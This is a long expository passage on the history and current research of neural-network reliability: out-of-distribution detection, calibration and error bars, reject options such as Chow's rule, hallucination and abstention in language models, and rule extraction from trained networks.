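Some dangerous inputs are familiar. If the reactor's operators switch to a catalyst that makes the reaction run away at 195 °C, a reading of 195 °C has the same density as before. The check accepts it and the network gives its old answer, which is now wrong. The relation between inputs and right answers has changed while the inputs have not, so no method that uses only the inputs can detect the change, including error bars that widen where training data are sparse. Detecting it requires comparing the network's answers with what happened in the reactor. False alarms are also common. If a plant moves to a new but healthy way of running, the check will raise alarms until someone updates its model of what is normal.

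Inputs made up of many values cause a different problem. If an engineer divides the range of each value into ten intervals, two values give 100 combinations to cover with data and twelve give a trillion. A small colour image has 3,072 values. Deep learning seemed to offer a way round this, because large networks can learn the probability density of whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether Bishop's check would work with such models. They trained one on photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers.

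The model assigned a higher probability density to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind it was trained on. The usual score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each value in an image, so a lower score means a higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times that of a typical photograph. Any density threshold low enough to accept the photographs would also accept the house numbers. Two other types of density model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the photographs than to the house numbers.

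The simplicity of the images seems to explain much of this. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that the models consistently gave the highest densities to simple images and the lowest to complex ones, and that correcting for complexity made the models useful detectors again.

High density is also unreliable for a geometrical reason. In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 values, the density is highest at the centre, which might be a plain grey image. But the distribution almost never produces an image close to that one. Nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from the centre, because far more of the space lies at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore flagged images with either unusually high or unusually low density in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs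 to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). This caught several of the cases that a simple threshold had missed, but the results varied drastically between types of model.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection that holds even for one measurement and a perfect density model. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 have the same density among normal data. But if both sources are equally common, a reading of 2 is about seven times as likely to be foreign as normal, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be normal as foreign. Telling the sources apart therefore requires the ratio of the two densities, and the training data supply only the normal one. Smyth's formula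 includes this ratio, which is why it needed an assumption about the unknown state. An engineer can make a reasonable assumption for a few well-chosen sensors, but it is much harder to say what "everything else" looks like for images.

### Out-of-distribution detection in 2025 and 2026

Most current methods for image classifiers rely on the classifier itself instead of modelling the inputs. Some measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about its answer. Li and colleagues argue that training doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A method based on distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because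 the network's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. Methods based on uncertainty did little better. Across 14 larger classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, such methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

The remedies of the 1990s are in use again, with the same weaknesses. Training on foreign images, now called outlier exposure, improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, because the network had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual. An extra "none of these" class worked only for foreign objects like those in training. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its foreign examples recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its own classes. Pomerleau's caution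 about broadly trained networks also looks justified. A modern image generator's training error, which measures how well it removes noise from an image, can be a very poor guide to whether the image is unfamiliar. Larger models and more varied training data help, but slowly, and even the largest model in the study made errors that no method using its internal representations could remove.

The title of Li and colleagues' paper is slightly overstated, however. They ask whether an input comes from a different source, whereas Bishop and Pomerleau wanted to know whether they could rely on the output. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a different collection as familiar. But those examples pose the same task, and no warning is needed if the model answers them correctly. Li and colleagues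 advise developers to decide whether they want a system to cope with a change or to report it. An engineer who needs a warning should test it against the system's actual errors, as Pomerleau did.

"Unfamiliar" is harder to define for large language models, because their training data include much of what people have written. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still considers them limited by those data, and warns of overconfident mistakes on rare cases and in new domains. It describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses the common practice of training a general model further for one job, such as answering a bank's customers. The method compares the probability of a text under the specialised model with its probability under the general one. "Thank you very much" is likely under both, so it is weak evidence that a text belongs to the bank's domain, while a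 question about overdraft fees is much more likely under the bank's model. The general model provides the half of the ratio that represents "everything else", for which Smyth had to assume a flat density.

Researchers now use the same ideas to detect hallucinations, fluent but false statements by a language model. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next word as a classification and applies detection methods from image research to it. The detectors need no extra training and only one answer from the model, and they achieved strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, where earlier methods had been less effective. They aim to find wrong answers and not just unfamiliar inputs, which is closer to Pomerleau's question.

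A run of small errors can carry an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, far from its training data, because its mistakes change its later inputs. ALVINN had this problem on a smaller scale, since a steering error changed the next image of the road. Each file or message an agent receives may look ordinary even when the combination is new, and a detector that scores one input at a time will miss that. ALVINN could also slow down in response to a warning, but an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may have no equally safe option.

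## Stating confidence and declining to answer

The right answer can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. Suppose a reactor has often run at 195 °C, and overheating followed 30 of every 100 readings at that temperature. A novelty check rightly accepts a new reading of 195 °C. But the reading doesn't determine whether the reactor will overheat this time, so the best a network can do is estimate the chance at 30%, and someone must then decide how to act on that estimate.

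This uncertainty comes from noise, meaning everything that affects the outcome and that the sensors do not measure. An output can also be uncertain because the training examples do not pin down the weights, so that quite different networks would fit them equally well. More examples reduce the ignorance about the weights but leave the noise as it was. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* (1996) separates the two in one line:

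*t* − *o* = (*f* − *o*) + *ξ*,

where *t* is the value someone later observes, *o* is the network's output, *f* is the true average for that input and *ξ* is the noise. A confidence interval covers only *f* − *o*, which is what an engineer needs when deciding whether to collect more data. An operator who wants to know how high the pressure might go needs a prediction interval, which covers *t* − *o* and is wider.

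### What a classifier's output means

Around 1990 many people who used classifiers treated an output of 0.3 as a failed attempt at 0 or 1, and took it as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, showed that 0.3 may be exactly right. Let *p* be the true probability of overheating for some input. The target in training is then 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and if the network outputs *y*, its average squared error is

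*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = (*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The network cannot change the last term, and the other term is smallest when *y* = *p*. For the readings at 195 °C, an output of 0 has an average error of 0.30, an output of 1 has 0.70, and an output of 0.3 has only 0.21. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0.3, although no example has 0.3 as its target. Cross-entropy, the other common measure of error, averages −*p* ln *y* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *y*), which is also smallest at *y* = *p*. With one output for each of several classes, the same argument applies to every output.

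Statisticians had known the two-class result since at least 1973. Richard and Lippmann gave short general proofs and stressed the conditions. The proofs concern the best possible output over unlimited data. A real network also has to be large enough to represent the probabilities, and its training has to find good weights. In simulations where the true probabilities were known, the outputs of a multilayer perceptron with 24 hidden units and 4,000 examples per class followed them closely. The match was worse with 1,000 examples per class or with fewer hidden units, and poorest for inputs that were rare in training.

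Richard and Lippmann suggested two checks on a trained classifier. Its outputs for the different classes should add up to 1, and each output, averaged over the training data, should equal the frequency of its class. These checks can reveal a poor network, but a poor network can also pass both. If 10% of the training examples overheated, a network that ignored its input and always gave a 10% probability of overheating would pass. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since calibration only requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, but it would not distinguish risky cases from safe ones, as a useful network must.

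A network's output probabilities also depend on the proportions of the classes in its training data. Developers often train on equal numbers of faulty and healthy cases because real faults are rare. Suppose such a network gives a 90% probability of a fault, but only 1% of cases in the plant are faulty. Developers can correct the output by dividing each class's probability by its share of the training data, multiplying by its real share, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.9 ÷ 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.018 for a fault and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.198 for no fault, so the corrected probability of a fault is 0.018 ÷ 0.216, or about 8%. The correction needs no retraining, but it works only if faulty and healthy cases each look the same in the plant as they did in training.

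### Error bars

A network that predicts a quantity, such as a pressure, needs an error bar instead of a class probability. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), and MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, obtained error bars by treating the weights themselves as uncertain. The calculation begins with a prior, a spread of weights that seem plausible before training. The data then narrow this spread. MacKay approximated what remains by a bell curve around the best weights, which gives the variance of a prediction as

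*σ*²(*x*) = *σ*<sub>noise</sub>² + *g*(*x*)ᵀ *A*⁻¹ *g*(*x*).

Here *g*(*x*) lists how much the output for input *x* changes with each weight. The matrix *A* measures how tightly the prior and the data together constrain the weights. The second term is large when the output depends on weights that the data constrain only weakly.

For example, a model with a single weight *w* predicts the change in a reactor's pressure as *wx*, where *x* is the temperature's deviation from normal in units of 10 °C. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 bar, all the recordings come from 10 °C above or below normal, and the prior is too broad to affect the result. With *n* recordings, the variance of *w* is 1/*n*, so the variance of the prediction is 1 + *x*²/*n*.

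| Recordings | Error bar at 10 °C from normal | Error bar at 60 °C from normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1.1 bar | ±3.2 bar |
| 100 | ±1.0 bar | ±1.2 bar |

More recordings shrink the error bar towards the 1 bar of noise, but not below it. The ±1.2 bar at 60 °C is correct only if pressure follows a straight line that far, which no recording shows. If pressure rises sharply at 40 °C above normal, the error bar is badly wrong. MacKay's framework helps somewhat because it also calculates the "evidence" for a model, which can expose poor assumptions and rank rival models. However, recordings from within 10 °C of normal would barely distinguish a straight line from a curve that bends later.

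*On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) examines how these error bars depend on the location of the training data. Williams and colleagues started with a model that divides the inputs into bins and learns one value for each. If a bin contains *n* examples, the part of the variance due to uncertainty in the weights is about *σ*<sub>noise</sub>²/*n*, as for any average of *n* measurements. This part is therefore inversely proportional to the density of the data. Bishop, whose novelty check used the density directly, had conjectured such a relationship the year before. Williams and colleagues derived an approximate version for smoother models and saw the same pattern in simulations, including one with a small multilayer perceptron.

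The link supports error bars less than it appears to, because it holds only where data are plentiful, and there most of the variance comes from noise anyway. With 100 examples in a bin, uncertainty in the weights contributes about 1% as much variance as the noise. Williams and colleagues also found that where data are scarce, one isolated training example is enough to pull the total variance near it below twice the noise variance. The error bar there is then at most 1.41 times as wide as it would be from noise alone. If the model uses the same noise level everywhere, that level comes from the regions with the most data. A single recording of a cold start would then make predictions for cold starts look almost as dependable as those for normal running.

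Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), had already dropped the assumption of constant noise. They gave the network a second output, *s*², to predict the variance of its own error, and trained both outputs to minimise the average of

½ [(*t* − *y*)²/*s*² + ln *s*²].

A large *s*² reduces the penalty for a bad prediction but raises the second term, so the best *s*² for a given kind of input is the average squared error on that kind of input. Nix and Weigend trained the network in three stages. They first trained it to predict the quantity on half of the data, then trained it to predict the size of its errors on the other half, because an overfitted network's errors on its own training examples are too small. Finally, they trained everything together on a new split.

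On artificial data, the error bars were almost exactly right. If errors follow a bell curve, 68.3% should fall within one error bar and 95.4% within two. On new cases, the shares were 67.0% and 94.6%. For measurements of a laser's fluctuating intensity, 94.9% of errors fell within two error bars on the training data, but only 88.0% did on new data. Errors larger than two error bars were therefore more than twice as common on new data as they should have been. The network learns its error bars, so they can fail to generalise like any other output.

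These learned error bars also leave out uncertainty about the weights, so they don't necessarily widen where there are no data. Bishop and Qazaz pointed out in 1996 that fitting the prediction and the noise together by maximum likelihood, as Nix and Weigend did, can systematically underestimate the noise. For example, a constant fitted to two readings lands halfway between them, and the variance around it is on average half the true variance. Bishop and Qazaz used a Bayesian treatment to correct for this.

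### When to refer a case

Stated confidence is useful mainly if somebody acts on it. One possible action is the reject option, in which the classifier declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another system. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for this before multilayer perceptrons were in use. It follows from comparing average costs. Let an error cost *c*<sub>e</sub> and a referral *c*<sub>r</sub>, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely class. Answering costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>e</sub> on average, so referral is cheaper when

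1 − *p* > *c*<sub>r</sub>/*c*<sub>e</sub>.

If a misread cheque costs a bank $5 to correct and having a clerk read a cheque costs 25 cents, the machine should refer every cheque it has more than a 5% chance of misreading. If the clerk also misreads one cheque in a hundred, a referral costs 30 cents on average and the threshold rises to 6%. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) note in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* that, with two classes, referral is never worthwhile when it costs more than half as much as an error, because guessing at random is right half the time.

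Errors in safety-critical work seldom all cost the same. Suppose that missing an overheating reactor costs $1,000,000, an unnecessary shutdown costs $50,000, and slowing the process while an engineer checks costs $10,000. The average costs are then:

| Probability of overheating | Do nothing | Shut down | Refer to engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **$5,000** | $49,750 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $49,000 | **$10,000** |
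| 30% | $300,000 | $35,000 | **$10,000** |
| 90% | $900,000 | **$5,000** | $10,000 |

Referral costs least when the chance is between 1% and 80%. A wrong estimate of 2% from the network would therefore do no harm here, because it is still high enough to call the engineer, but at 0.5% nobody would look. The figures also assume that the engineer arrives in time and gets it right.

AT&T's cheque reader relied on bank clerks to handle the cheques it declined to read. It cut the written amount into pieces in many different ways, and a network scored each piece as each possible character. Every complete reading then received a total penalty. The confidence in the best reading was *e*<sup>−penalty</sup> for that reading divided by the sum of the same quantity over all readings. With three readings and penalties of 1, 2 and 4, the confidence in the best one is 71%. The network also had a "junk" class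 for badly formed characters and for fragments produced by wrong cuts.

Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio (1997), in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, tested their system on a natural mixture of business and personal cheques. It read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. This was close to the level at which banks had calculated that a machine would pay for itself, and one bank began using the system in June 1996. The errors were 1% of all cheques, but about 2% of those the system accepted. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, a later version read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and again misread 1%.

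Chow's rule gives the fewest referrals for a given error rate, provided the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can improve on the rule. Separate thresholds make sense if a network is overconfident about one class, since a single threshold would accept too many of those cases. Bartlett and Wegkamp avoided the probabilities and trained a classifier directly to minimize the loss from errors and referrals, counting each error as 1 and each referral as *d*. Their training penalty rises (1 − *d*)/*d* times as steeply on the wrong side of the decision boundary as on the right side, which is nine times as steeply for *d* = 0.1. They proved that the ideal solution under this penalty is Chow's rule. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) still starts from Chow's method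 of assigning a loss to each error and referral.

No threshold catches a wrong answer to which the network assigns a high probability. The network that learned to recognise the faulty pressure gauge would give high probabilities on every reading from that vessel, so the rule would accept them all.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

Small networks often gave usable probabilities in practice. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks were among the best calibrated of the methods it compared on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer networks were no longer well calibrated. It compared a five-layer LeNet, from the same family as the cheque reader's recogniser, with a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 categories. The deeper network made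 fewer errors (31% against 45%), but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy.

The 1991 proofs were still correct, but one of their conditions no longer held. A small network cannot memorize which 30 of the 100 readings at 195 °C came before overheating, so it outputs about 0.3 for all of them. A very large network can distinguish those 30 by accidental details and output nearly 1 for them and nearly 0 for the rest. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights still reduce the cross-entropy, so training keeps raising its confidence after accuracy on new cases has stopped improving.

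Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which takes little computation, could correct much of this error. A classifier usually turns its final sums into probabilities by raising *e* to each sum and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides all the sums by one number *T*, which the developer chooses on separate examples. With sums of 4, 2 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 87%, or 67% if *T* = 2. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1.

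The remedy depends on the examples used to choose *T*. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues distorted test images by increasing amounts and found that calibration deteriorated, even when it had been good on clean images. Groups of separately trained networks deteriorated least. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, so depth and size do not fully explain poor calibration.

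### Language models that guess

A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and cross-entropy training pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the initial training, but matched it much less well after the further training that made the model a helpful assistant.

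Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the probability a model gives a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true. A cheque for $342 has one correct reading in digits, whereas "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" share one meaning and divide its probability between them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. This detects made-up answers that change from one sample to the next, but misses a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

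A good confidence score is not enough to make a model decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, which it cannot earn by admitting ignorance. In Chow's terms, such a test penalizes a referral as much as an error, so the best policy is never to refer. Developers who select models by their benchmark scores will therefore get models that guess.

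OpenAI published an example with the paper, comparing two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

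Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that graders should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, the same ratio as in Bartlett and Wegkamp's training penalty. The ratios match because both penalties implement Chow's rule, and the grading scheme is that rule with *t* = 1 − *d* and the scores rescaled. Stating the threshold also deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an error. The bank knew roughly what a misread cheque cost, but a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a question about a drug comes from a quiz player or a nurse.

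The argument accounts better for why guessing persists than for where false answers come from, which Kalai and colleagues explain separately. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for predicting one that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Changing the scoring would make declining worthwhile only for a model that can tell which facts it lacks, and it would not supply those facts.

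In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models can decline to answer, using 20 collections of questions. Many of the questions had no answer, a false premise or too little information. Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This fits the argument about incentives, since such training usually rewards only a correct final answer, but there may be other causes.

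Damani, Puri and colleagues changed that reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model writes an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. This is the squared-error argument of 1991 applied to a written answer. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question not used in training, whereas the ordinary reward made calibration worse. The method needs questions whose answers a program can mark, and much of what people ask a language model has no answer key.

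## Making a network comprehensible by extracting rules

A well-calibrated output of 90% gives an operator good reason to act on an alarm, but it does not show which readings produced the figure. From the late 1980s onwards, researchers tried to fill this gap with rule extraction, deriving readable if-then rules or a decision tree from a trained network. They hoped to match the explanations given by expert systems, the main kind of commercial AI in the 1980s. An expert system can justify a conclusion by listing the rules it applied, because its developers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas a multilayer perceptron has only weights to list.

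### Who wanted explanations, and for what

Diederich (2008) recounts in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that developers of expert systems believed users would not accept a program without at least a limited ability to explain itself. Assessors of safety-critical systems wanted to find the regions where a network would go wrong and to compare its behaviour with a specification. Engineers later extracted rules from a NASA flight-control network. Scientists hoped that a network had found unknown relationships in their data. Builders of expert systems hoped to get rules from a network instead of from long interviews with specialists.

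A doctor wants the reasons for one patient's diagnosis, while an assessor wants an account of how the network handles every input, including the ones it gets wrong. A scientist wants rules that are true of the world and may not care whether they describe the network.

*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes how Gallant's 1988 medical system explained a single conclusion to a doctor. The program added the findings that supported the conclusion to a rule, largest weight first, until their total weight exceeded that of all the unused findings. Suppose fever has a weight of 5, rash 3, cough 2 and fatigue 1, and each finding counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. Fever alone is not enough, because 5 is less than 3 + 2 + 1. Fever and rash give 8 against 3, so the rule "if fever and rash, then this disease" holds whatever the other two findings are. Doctors judged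 the system's rules "reasonable", though Baron noted that measuring the quality of a set of rules remained difficult.

Expert systems were not always a good model to copy. Diederich points out that a list of applied rules explains little if the rules are badly organised or have hundreds of conditions each, and rules extracted from networks often had the same fault.

### Translating each unit into a rule

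One family of methods translates a network into rules one unit at a time. If every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, each unit works like a rule that is either satisfied or not. The extraction program then looks for sets of inputs whose weights are large enough to switch the unit on whatever the other inputs are. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra input, so programs had to limit the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

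Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many such rules were variations on one pattern, "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Their M-of-N method looks for that pattern directly. Suppose a hidden unit in the reactor network has nine yes-or-no inputs and switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 10.

| Inputs | Weights after training | Weight in the rule |
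|---|---|---|
| Temperature high; pressure high; coolant flow low; temperature rising fast | 5.2, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 | 5.1 each |
| Stirrer slow; feed rate high; vent partly closed | 3.6, 3.4, 3.5 | 3.5 each |
| Night shift; new batch of raw material | 0.5, 0.4 | removed |

1. The method groups similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. It gives every connection in a group the group's average weight.
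3. It removes groups that cannot matter. The last two inputs add at most 0.9. The highest sum that the other seven can reach without exceeding 10 is 5.1 + 3.5 = 8.6, and 9.5 is still too low to switch the unit on.
4. It retrains the units' thresholds while the weights stay fixed, to repair any damage from the first three steps. This unit needs no repair.
5. It writes down the rule: the unit is on if 5.1 × (main warnings) + 3.5 × (secondary warnings) exceeds 10.
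6. It removes the arithmetic where it can. The unit is on if at least two main warnings hold, or one main and two secondary warnings, or all three secondary warnings.

The weights of 5.1 and 3.5 and the threshold of 10 come from an example by Towell and Shavlik. Without the M-of-N form, describing the same unit would take 19 if-then rules.

A cruder version of the third step discards any group that no training example needs for a correct answer. This keeps the rules short, but if the training data contain no cold starts, it could delete the one input that matters during a cold start.

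Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, from 57 consecutive letters of the sequence. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. A set of rules from the biological literature was too strict and recognised none of the promoters. A program turned these rules into a network's starting weights, which backpropagation then corrected. Each hidden unit therefore began with a name and a meaning, and the extraction method assumed that training had not changed the meaning.

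The method extracted nine rules from a trained network of about 3,000 connections. Across repeated tests, the accuracy of its rules did not differ from that of the networks by a statistically significant amount. An older exhaustive search method, with limits to keep it manageable, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and did significantly worse. Several of the biologists' original rules concerned the twist of the DNA molecule, but after training, the network no longer used them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence against that part of the theory.

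They described their nine rules as "somewhat murky", which is fair. One rule adds 3.8 times the number of matches with one DNA pattern to 3.0 times the number with a second, subtracts 3.0 times the number with a third, and checks whether the result exceeds 10. This is still a weighted sum with a threshold, much like the unit the rule came from.

Artificial problems provided a stricter test because the correct rules were known in advance. In one problem, an imaginary robot counted as a "monk" if exactly two of six statements about it were true. Written as ordinary if-then rules, this takes 15 rules with six conditions each. The researchers gave networks a damaged version of the rules, trained them on examples and extracted rules from the trained networks. Whenever the M-of-N method learned to classify all the robots in this problem, it had recovered the exact rule. But 7 of the 15 kinds of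 damage left the network unable to learn even its training examples, and these networks rarely contained a correct rule to extract.

### Questioning the network from outside

The M-of-N method depends on units that are nearly on or off and that keep their meaning. The reactor network from the worked example meets neither condition, since its hidden units gave 0.73 and 0.38. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which avoids the problem by not examining the network's internals. It treats the network as an oracle that classifies any input it is given, and grows a decision tree from those classifications.

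TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then builds the tree one question at a time, and each question can have the M-of-N form. To pick where to add the next question, it scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 5% disagreement scores 0.02, and one that receives 10% with 30% disagreement scores 0.03, so TREPAN adds a question to the second branch first.

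An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples as it goes deeper, because each question divides the remaining data. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to classify them. If a branch holds only inputs with high temperature and low flow, the new inputs satisfy both conditions. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question, and it stopped at 15 questions per tree.

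Craven and Shavlik compared the trees that TREPAN extracted from neural networks with the networks themselves and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which TREPAN's tree and the network gave the same answer.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions: C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
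| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

On every task, the trees TREPAN extracted from networks were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer questions, but an M-of-N question can contain many conditions. Its promoter trees had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2).

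The fidelity figures need a baseline. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, even if neither was derived from the other. By comparison, 85.7% fidelity for promoters is not impressive. TREPAN's invented inputs are another weak point, because it draws each value separately from its usual range, within the limits set by the tree's earlier questions. It may therefore combine a very high temperature with a very low pressure even if the two never occur together. The network still classifies such inputs, and the tree may then use questions to describe classifications that have no basis in the training data.

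### Four kinds of quality

By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods to classify, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. It classifies methods partly by expressive power, which is the form the rules can take, such as simple if-then rules or M-of-N rules. Another criterion is translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network. Decompositional methods, like Towell and Shavlik's, analyse each unit in the network, pedagogical methods, like TREPAN, use only its inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two approaches. The scheme also covers how much computing a method needs and whether it works only on specially trained networks.

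The part that lasted best is the definition of rule quality, which has four components:

- Accuracy: the rules classify new cases correctly.
- Fidelity: the rules give the same answers as the network.
- Consistency: if developers train the network again and extract new rules, those rules classify new cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility: people can understand the rules, which researchers usually measured by counting rules and conditions.

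Consistency as defined here is a weak requirement. If temperature and pressure always rise together in the plant, rules from one training run could rely on temperature and rules from the next on pressure, and the two sets would count as consistent even though they would give an operator different reasons for the same alarm.

The number of conditions in a set of rules is also a poor measure of how understandable it is. Diederich extracted seven rules with 17 conditions from a support vector machine, a rival type of classifier, that identified the author of business news articles. One rule attributes an article to the author if "interest" never appears, "percent" is frequent and "product" is rare. The rule is short, but few readers could say what it reveals about the author. Diederich warned that a classifier of this kind may really be detecting an author's favourite topics. A reader might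 suspect this from the rules, but hardly from the weights.

### Why fidelity and comprehensibility pull apart

Suppose a unit has four binary inputs with weights of 7.0, 5.5, 4.6 and 3.3, and switches on when the total exceeds 10. If an extraction program groups the four inputs and gives each the average weight of 5.1, the rule becomes "at least two of the four". This rule is easy to remember but wrong for two of the 16 possible combinations, because 5.5 + 3.3 and 4.6 + 3.3 are both below 10. The exact rule is "the first together with any other, or the second and third together". That is still readable, but with forty unequal weights the exact rule may run to thousands of lines, while the approximate one stays the same length.

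Fidelity also conflicts with accuracy. If the reactor network is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a perfectly faithful set of rules must give the same wrong answers in the other 100. Anyone who corrects those answers improves the rules, but the rules no longer describe the network. A high fidelity score can conceal this problem, as Towell and Shavlik's results on their training examples show. (Splice junctions, their second problem, are the boundaries of the parts of DNA that cells cut out when making proteins.)

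| Task and method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, limited search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, limited search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The M-of-N rules almost always agreed with the network when it was right, but seldom when it was wrong. On new splice-junction cases, they were slightly more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik thought that extraction removes small weights that only fit accidents of the training data. The rules therefore help a scientist who wants the underlying pattern, but they are close to the opposite of what a safety assessor needs because they leave out most of the network's mistakes.

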